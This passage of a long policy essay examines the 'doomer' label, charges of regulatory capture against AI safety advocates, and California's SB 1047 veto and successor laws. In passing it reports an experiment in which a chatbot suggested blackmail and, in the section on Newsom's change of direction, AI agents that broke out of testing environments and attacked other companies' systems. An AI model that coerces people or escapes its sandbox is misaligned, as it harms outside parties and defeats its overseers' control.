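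The accelerationists benefited too. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* says these events brought the movement into the mainstream, and Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* says Altman's return gave it "a burst of momentum". Within weeks Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, warned against the movement by name.

Much of this rested on a misreading. Fortune (2023) reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, said the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety. *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* recounts later testimony by Ilya Sutskever, another of those directors, that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, so trust and safety were not wholly separate. But that complaint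 is about an executive's honesty, and directors of any company might make it.

The crisis probably did more to popularize the label and e/acc than any open letter. It came from a private decision by a small group that would not explain itself, so it is poor evidence for keeping quiet. Public warnings did contribute, because by November journalists already knew a story about two camps and could fit an unexplained dismissal into it. That story would have been harder to tell if the board had given its reasons on the first day.

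### The label in Washington

By 2025 government officials were using the word "doomer". That August OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the Trump administration on AI and crypto, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another investor working in the White House, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes both remarks.

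Karnofsky had worried that people who only half understood the danger would relax when early systems seemed harmless, and the officials' reaction was close to that. Their inference was weak even at the time. Stuart Russell replied that the case for concern had never required AGI to be imminent, and the rapid progress of 2026 has made the officials' confidence look premature.

Sacks later blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' negative feelings about AI. The phrase suggests a well-funded network that manufactures fear, and a network certainly exists. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes the case at length. It names the donors Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and criticizes journalists for quoting warnings without mentioning who pays for them. It also cites a 2024 boast by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that the site's ideas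 had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

Most of this criticism is about quiet work. Over a decade, donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions and placing people in laboratories, think tanks and government. Critics could have attacked that spending even if the advocates had never published an open letter, and secrecy would have made it look worse. Journalists have good reason to report who funds a warning, but no one can judge from the funding whether the warning is true.

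The other half of Sacks's charge, that this network caused the public's hostility, has less evidence to support it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. If advocates had created the hostility, people would probably worry more about what the advocates discuss most.

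### Paid creators

In 2026 the advocates began to spend seriously on reaching the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required online video makers to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science program SciShow drew 1.8 million.

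This gave accelerationists a more concrete complaint. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accused "doomers" of holding back American progress. These PACs were also using large donations to influence the public, so their objection can't simply have been to paid persuasion. Viewers still have reason to want to know who sponsored a video, whichever side paid for it.

Some of the content also deserved criticism. An AI safety video by Drew Spartz flopped when its title mentioned an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail. It reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" to "murder", based on a detail in the same research paper. Karnofsky feared in 2016 that journalists would distort the subject, but here an advocate chose the most alarming word because it attracted more viewers.

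Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, said that money going to both camps had polarized the field. She said policymakers now saw AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, and she thought civil rights were getting too little attention as a result, which harms people who never joined either camp.

### Violence and the warnings

The most serious charge against the advocates is that their language encourages violence. After someone firebombed Altman's home in April 2026, Lehane and other industry figures blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". An online newsletter under the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI, whose public chat server the suspect had used, condemned the attack.

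Freethink's essay argues that people who believe humanity's survival is at stake may think anything is justified. It mentions talk of burning down laboratories, shooting developers and bombing data centers, but these examples differ a great deal. Sherman's remark about laboratories was reckless, and he came to regret it. The best-known proposal to bomb data centers is from Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, in which he wanted governments to be willing to use force to uphold an international agreement, as they sometimes do with other treaties. Someone can reject that proposal as dangerous without treating it as an invitation to private violence.

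Still, this harm depends on publicity more than any other in the label's history. Private briefings for officials would probably not have reached a 20-year-old with no role in the field, but a popular book and an open chat server could. One attack does not show how much the warnings contributed to it, and millions of people have heard them without hurting anyone. But an advocate who expects to reach millions should expect a few of them to be unstable or violent. Avoiding threats and condemning attacks promptly can reduce the risk of violence but not remove it.

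### What the label changed

It is hard to find a vote that the word "doomer" changed. California passed SB 53, its first major law on the safety of advanced AI, while Sacks was using the word in Washington. Alex Bores's loss is a more plausible example of a label affecting a vote, since Leading the Future had attacked him as an ally of effective altruists, but nobody can separate the effect of that association from that of the money spent against him.

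The label doesn't seem to have left the advocates short of money either, because they were spending more on reaching the public in 2026 than before. Toner lost her seat on OpenAI's board in the settlement that brought Altman back, but the employees who threatened to leave had their own reasons for wanting him. Sacks and Krishnan gave accelerationists a strong position in the White House, but both were technology investors who would have had reasons to oppose regulation anyway.

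The word "doomer" has probably had more effect on whom officials listen to. It covers both people who think catastrophe is nearly certain and people who think it is possible, so an official can use it to dismiss a cautious proposal by associating it with an extreme one. Leicht reports that administration officials discounted advice from groups with ties to the main funders, which fits this pattern, although the officials objected to the money and the politics as well as the beliefs. Advocates who want detailed rules have the most need for access to officials, and they often had the mildest views.

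If the advocates had stayed quiet in 2023, e/acc would still have existed, Andreessen would still have had his investments and his theory of stagnation, and OpenAI's board would probably still have fallen out with Altman. ChatGPT would have given all of them a large audience. Publicity made the movement bigger and angrier, mainly by giving it well-known opponents and a demand to rally against, the pause. The evidence is too limited to measure precisely how much publicity contributed, but it supports the view that the warnings gave the movement a target much better than the view that they created it.

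## The accusation of regulatory capture

Opponents have also accused AI risk advocates of helping the biggest AI companies shut out their competitors. This accusation is harder to answer than the label "doomer", because it can be true even of sincere advocates.

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that established companies often want regulation because rules that are expensive to follow keep new competitors out. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they sold more when the legal shops closed. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument, and their sincerity made them more useful to the bootleggers, who profited without ever having to meet them.

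In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture more broadly, as any case where industry influence produces a policy that goes against the public interest. By this definition, a company that gets a good safety law weakened or blocked could also be guilty of capture. Most people who talk about capture in AI mean only Stigler's version.

### How the charge spread in 2023

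On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. He asked senators not to burden smaller companies, and Fortune (2023) reported that he said he was against regulatory capture. But critics noticed that the head of the best-known AI company was asking the government to decide who could compete with it.

Three weeks later, Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) applied Yandle's theory to AI. His Baptists believed in existential risk: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money as a government-protected cartel. He added that some apparent Baptists were really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups paid them to spread panic. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

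Andreessen's main example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform of 2010. He wrote that reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but that the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. This is weak evidence, because banks can grow after a law for many reasons. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule can suit a group that has not captured it.

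In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the research team Google Brain, said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture. Both critics had interests of their own, since licensing threatened Meta's strategy of giving its models away and Ng ran a fund that invested in AI startups. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusers because of such interests, and list Andreessen and LeCun among their examples.

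That month Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Washington towards speculative dangers, and towards licensing rules that would help companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. In December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for a different group of congressional AI fellows.

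### Sacks against Anthropic

By 2025 one of the accusers, David Sacks, worked in the White House. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media, Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

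Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company and that Amodei answered Sacks by stressing his agreement with Vice President JD Vance.

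Clark's essay set off the quarrel, but Sacks's complaint about state regulation stemmed more concretely from Anthropic's support for California's SB 53. Anthropic had endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom had signed it two weeks before the essay appeared. A company that lobbied for the same law without publishing essays would probably still have annoyed Sacks, though he would have had less reason to mention fear.

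### "Go ahead and pace the frontier"

In September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories called for AI development to slow down, and Amodei asked for rules to help make that happen. Sacks, who had left his White House job in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told them to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he rejected two things he thought they wanted in return, an exemption from antitrust law, "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would override product liability. If the companies did not slow down, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, quote that remark alongside one from Vance, who said that people who believe they are building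 Frankenstein should stop instead of asking the government for regulation.

Vance had already told reporters that the companies' "begging" for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not name any companies or say what they hoped to gain.

Sacks's test of sincerity is poor. In Grace's game, a side that expects its rival to build does better by building too. A laboratory that sincerely fears disaster may therefore keep building until something binds its rivals too, and we should expect it to ask for a rule. Antitrust law generally restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, so the companies had a reason to ask for protection instead of simply agreeing with each other. Sacks's argument is stronger against a company that is clearly ahead, which could slow down a little without losing its lead.

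President Trump raised a different objection. In a post reproduced in a partisan blog article, *Vice President JD Vance Comments on AI Frontier Companies Requesting Govt Regulation* (sundance, 2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. Rules that bankrupt the AI companies cannot also make them a secure cartel. Trump and Sacks could both be right only if the companies were publicly asking for strict rules while expecting mild ones.

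### The version from the left

Critics on the left often make the same accusation but want stronger government regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they got in its way. Amodei wanted every leading laboratory to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. He cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf points out that they are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that evaluators who work inside Anthropic for a fraction of its salaries would eventually apply for jobs there, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Sacks had also questioned METR's independence, but Karpf wants the government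 to supervise the laboratories, and cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the law much more aggressively.

*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) calls the companies' plans to coordinate "cartelization" and suggests that they may really want a slowdown because of their finances rather than safety. So if the companies had followed Sacks's advice and agreed among themselves to slow down, part of the left would have accused them of collusion.

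Other critics worry that talk of safety leads to too little regulation. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use technical measures, including evaluations and alignment methods, to influence the law. By presenting these measures as solutions, a company can argue for lighter oversight. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and recorded 249 cases of what they regard as capture. The count cannot show how often companies tried and failed to influence policy, but many people clearly see the danger as industry escaping regulation.

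### Whether the advocates were sincere

Andreessen said people who build AI while warning about it should be judged by their actions. Musk signed the open letter of March 2023 about two weeks after registering his AI company, xAI. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is real but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Altman did put off OpenAI's share sale in September 2026, citing safety, though a company short of money might also have other reasons to wait. Chief executives have mixed motives, and outsiders cannot separate them.

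The charge is much weaker against advocates who don't run AI companies. Yudkowsky was worried long before today's AI industry existed to protect. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, which would destroy the business that a cartel is supposed to make profitable. Hinton left Google before warning the public. And if safety researchers wanted money, most could earn more at AI companies. Karpf keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000.

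Sacks extended the charge to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Most voters do not seem to share this suspicion. In a poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60 percent of the electorate thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers", after three years of prominent people saying they were not.

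### Whether the rules would have helped incumbents

Sincere advocates can still play the Baptists' role for companies that profit from regulation, so the effect of their rules matters more than their motives. A rule that cost every AI developer $10 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company with revenue of $10 billion and half from a startup with revenue of $20 million, creating the barrier to entry that Stigler described. If the rule exempted companies with revenue of up to $500 million, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties, the startup would pay nothing and a company just above the threshold would pay 2 percent. The cost would then fall on established companies, although a startup might still worry about growing past the threshold.

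Even when a rule exempts small companies, it can give a company that already does the required testing an advantage over rivals of its own size, because that company has little extra to pay. This is the most plausible version of the case against Anthropic.

If Stigler's theory explains the push for AI rules, the biggest companies should support binding proposals and smaller rivals should oppose them. Companies' positions on the main American proposals have only partly matched this prediction.

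| Proposal | Companies in favor | Companies against it or trying to weaken it | Exempt by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing (2023) | OpenAI, Microsoft | Google and IBM preferred existing regulators; Andreessen Horowitz opposed it | Less capable systems, in Altman's version |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic, with reservations, after amendments; Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, many startups | Models costing under $100 million to train |
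| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead; trade groups opposed it | Companies with revenue of up to $500 million, from the heaviest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version | Andreessen Horowitz opposed it; Anthropic's Clark called an earlier draft too broad | Companies with revenue of up to $500 million, in the final version |

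Most of the companies that stood to gain the most from a regulatory barrier fought the bills that might have created one. The AI Now Institute, a left-leaning research group, says large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might", although the bill covered a very narrow class of models. OpenAI backed licensing when it was only an idea, then opposed the first major bill. In Europe it lobbied to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's "high risk" category, which carries the strictest duties. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator partly because companies might capture it, observes that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules rather than sought new barriers.

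Anthropic fits the regulatory capture theory better because it supported binding rules more than once. But it was large enough that the rules would apply to it too, and it was smaller than Google or Meta when it endorsed SB 53. Its support is consistent with concern about safety, a wish to burden its rivals, or both. Clark objected that the early New York draft could hurt smaller companies, which seems to count against the idea that Anthropic wanted to crush them.

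The prediction about small rivals was more accurate. Many startups opposed SB 1047 even though it exempted them, and the young French company Mistral lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models in Europe. Startups often build on models that larger companies give away, and they feared losing access if those companies became legally responsible for what others did with the models. Their investors may have influenced them too. One investor that opposed the bill, Andreessen Horowitz, had money in large AI companies as well as small ones, so it was not simply an outsider.

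The charge is strongest against licensing and pauses, because a newcomer needs permission to enter a licensed industry and a pause stops anyone from overtaking the leader. The laws that passed mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, which is a much lower barrier. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes two laws that go further and address auditing. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but only for "large frontier AI developers". California has created an official status for independent evaluators without requiring any developer to use one.

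In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that built general-purpose models. Most feared the opposite kind of capture, in which industry would obtain weak rules or none, though most did not think American AI policy had been captured yet. The sample was small and the interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047, but that fight went the way these experts feared.

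### Whether the money compromised them

The connections Politico described are real. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety, were also early investors in Anthropic, and Karnofsky, who helped direct Moskovitz's giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The super PACs that complain about "doomers" also say the advocates' rules would favor Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A donor who owns part of a company and pays for advice on how to regulate it has a conflict of interest, even if the donor would have given as much without the shares.

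But some of the groups the donors funded, including MIRI, ask for a halt that would badly hurt Anthropic. They should have avoided such proposals if the donors had bought a policy to suit the company. The subtler danger is that advocates with friends and funders in the industry keep quiet about these proposals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticizes its safety practices, told the Inquirer that many in the movement risk being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt the companies. If he is right, the money has weakened regulation, which is capture in Wei and colleagues' sense but not in Andreessen's.

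### Whether quieter advocates would have escaped the charge

This accusation arose partly from publicity. Nobody could have accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" if it had not warned publicly about AI's dangers, and Vance was suspicious of the laboratories because they asked for regulation so openly. The extinction statement of May 2023, published two weeks after Altman's testimony, listed campaigners beside chief executives, so critics could point to it as evidence of a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers.

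But funding fellows in Congress was the kind of quiet work that cautious advocates preferred, and it became a scandal because few people had known who was paying the fellows. If advocates had worked only in private, critics would have had more arrangements like this to discover.

Private advice is also where real capture is most likely. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture usually happens because policymakers know they are ignorant and seek advice from experts, many of whom work for the companies in question. In Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping what officials regard as the problem, more often than any other method of influence (15 of 17 interviews). Advocates who brief officials in private are also trying to set the agenda.

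Regulatory capture looks less likely in the public part of the process. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But they measured what commenters cited, not what officials believed, and earlier studies suggest that wealthy businesses have more influence than others on final rules.

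Advocates could have protected themselves better by keeping their distance from the companies. They could have declined to campaign alongside chief executives, published their funding sources, and supported rules that hurt the laboratories their friends had founded. These steps are all compatible with publicity, and some require it. The early caution worked against keeping this distance, because it included advice to stay on good terms with the people building AI.

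## Why California's SB 1047 was vetoed

AI risk advocates' clearest legislative defeat was the veto of SB 1047, a California bill meant to stop the most powerful AI models from causing a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and both houses passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. People who regret the publicity of 2023 can point to the bill's connection with warnings of extinction, but Newsom had other reasons for the veto, and he signed a weaker law exactly a year later.

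### What the bill required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations costing more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) somebody else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million. Nearly all startups spent far less than that.

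The bill would have required developers to guard against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. Neither this definition nor the legislature's findings mentioned extinction.

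Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy of the plan, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. A company that gave its model away did not have to shut down other people's copies. The developer had to test the model before release and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

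The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. A court could also award damages or order the company to stop. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court could compare the developer's precautions with those of its rivals.

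### How the bill changed

Earlier versions were stricter in some ways. According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, the bill Wiener introduced relied on a "positive safety determination", in which a developer concluded that a model did not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It also would have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers.

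In mid-August Wiener accepted a large set of amendments. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that they removed the division and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones. Wiener said the amendments addressed the industry's core concerns, though not every request. A few amendments made the bill stricter. The supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* notes that the division's guidance for auditors would have been optional, and that the attorney general could now seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misled the public.

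Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. Among leading AI companies, only Elon Musk's xAI supported the bill more strongly. Musk wrote that the decision was hard but that California should probably pass the bill.

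### Who wanted it and who didn't

The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly's 48 votes were six short of that. The Senate had passed an earlier version in May with only one vote against, so opposition had grown over the summer, but most legislators still voted for the bill after months of loud argument.

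OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) said that it preferred federal rules and warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of the state. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision, and that companies could not avoid the bill by moving because it would apply to any company doing business in California (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology.

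Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped start the boom in image recognition, gave the opposition academic credibility. She argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup, World Labs, but many academics without such ties shared her worry.

The most damaging opponents may have been Newsom's fellow Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco congresswoman and former Speaker of the House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems with the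 underlying construct of the bill".

Both sides had polls to cite. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that support among Californians rose from 59 percent in July to 70 percent in late August. In its questions, it described the bill as requiring safety tests and holding developers liable for catastrophes they had not taken care to prevent, which few people would oppose. The California Chamber of Commerce found only 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. In its question, it warned of a new state agency, huge fines on small startups and companies leaving the state. The warning about startups was misleading, given the $100 million threshold. After the veto, Economic Security California Action (2024), in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support*, accused Newsom of defying the public. But opinions that change this much with the wording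 are not firmly held, so he probably risked little with voters either way.

### What Newsom wrote

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how a model was used, so a large model would face strict standards even when it did something trivial. He wanted rules to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI's abilities were developing.

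Newsom accepted much of the advocates' case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that safety protocols and enforceable penalties were necessary. He disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. He also said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, rejecting OpenAI's main argument.

The complaint about size has some merit. The bill let a state agency revise the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum cost could change only with inflation, so the agency could not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found another gap. Fine-tuning apparently counted only if the original model was above 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could have started with a model just below that threshold, trained it much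 further and stayed exempt.

But fixing both problems would mean covering more models, which startups and academics would have fought even harder because the $100 million minimum was the bill's main protection for them. The complaint about use is weaker, because a model that answers homework questions may also be able to help someone build a weapon, and the bill's duties concerned only harms of that kind.

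### Other explanations for the veto

Newsom's later conduct is the best test of his reasons. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a test of company size. It takes no more account of how a model is used than SB 1047 did. If thresholds had been his decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. He could fairly reply that a rough threshold matters less when the law only makes companies publish documents than when it exposes them to large penalties, but that suggests he objected more to how heavy SB 1047's duties were than to which models the bill covered.

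Newsom's request for evidence fits the record better. On the day of the veto, he announced that a group of experts, with Li among its leaders, would study the most advanced models. Their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of catastrophe. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the final report appeared.

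Good evidence also suggests that Newsom feared for the state's economy. Near the start of his veto message, he wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Less than two weeks earlier, at a Salesforce conference, he had said he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers and about California's competitiveness. The state also relies heavily on income tax from high earners, many of whom work in technology.

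Pressure from industry and donors is harder to separate from this, because companies made their case by predicting economic damage. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom asking for a veto and calling the bill's requirements "premature", and CalChamber (2024) thanked him afterwards for protecting California's position as a "global hub of innovation". Nobody has produced evidence that a donor changed his mind. He was also willing to regulate AI companies on narrower subjects, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) counts 17 AI bills that he signed in the month before the veto. Most of those bills threatened the biggest developers much less than SB 1047 did, so they don't rule out the influence of money.

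The explanation most relevant to the early caution is that politicians disliked the bill's backers. One of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. The others were Encode, then Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Opponents often portrayed the bill as the work of people obsessed with science fiction, and Lofgren's complaint shows that this association put off at least one influential Democrat.

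Newsom mentioned neither extinction nor the sponsors in his veto message, but his wording suggests some sympathy with Lofgren. He contrasted SB 1047, which dealt with threats that "could emerge", with other bills on "specific, known risks", and he wrote of protecting the public from "real threats" and "actual threats". But many people who had never heard of the bill's sponsors would also have preferred to deal with known harms first. Two of those sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project, another group worried about catastrophe, and Newsom signed it.

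Fear of economic damage, which companies worked hard to encourage, was probably the main reason for the veto. Governor Newsom's wish for more evidence was probably also sincere, since he acted on it. The decision could have gone either way, and the sponsors' reputation may have driven away some respectable allies, but the evidence for that is indirect.

### The laws that followed

Senator Scott Wiener built SB 53 around promises that companies had already made. He presented it as a bill that "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that every large developer would have to keep them. It requires safety plans and incident reports, protects whistleblowers, and makes companies tell the state about the risks of models that they use only internally. An earlier draft passed one Assembly committee 10–0 (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

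Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the technology industry had successfully lobbied to weaken the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislators, described the state's AI requirements as "focused largely on the public reporting" of systems' capabilities, risks and failures.

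New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
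|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

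SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one small way. The state can fine a company for failing to publish its plan or report an incident even if nobody gets hurt, while SB 1047 kept its largest penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. But the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is trivial for a company with revenue in the billions.

Illinois revived SB 1047's requirement for annual independent audits in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, no state had required such audits before. They will start two years later than they would have under the California bill.

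### Newsom's change of direction

In 2026 Newsom revisited parts of the bill he had vetoed. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their testing environments and attacked other companies' systems, and in September Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a panic. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom responded to the growing alarm by ordering officials to recommend new rules, including for outside evaluators and a "kill switch". *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) notes that the order did not itself require a kill switch.

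The recommendations went further than SB 1047 in several respects. Wiener's 2024 bill would have let each company write its own safety plan and required the state to ask a court to stop a dangerous model. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the officials recommended that the state set minimum standards for all AI developers and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They also proposed independent testing throughout training, development and release, and a state power to limit "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. By then Newsom had signed SB 813, the law on independent evaluators, and AB 1405, which set up a register of AI auditors.

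These are still proposals. The campaign AI Special Session wants legislators to impose the limit on self-improvement immediately, which the report did not recommend. The campaign has asked Newsom to call them into special session before he leaves office in January 2027. If he doesn't, the decision will pass to a new governor.

Newsom's reversal fits his 2024 veto message quite well, since he had asked for evidence and had much more of it by 2026. It also fits a less flattering account, in which he resisted the industry only once public fear had made that popular.

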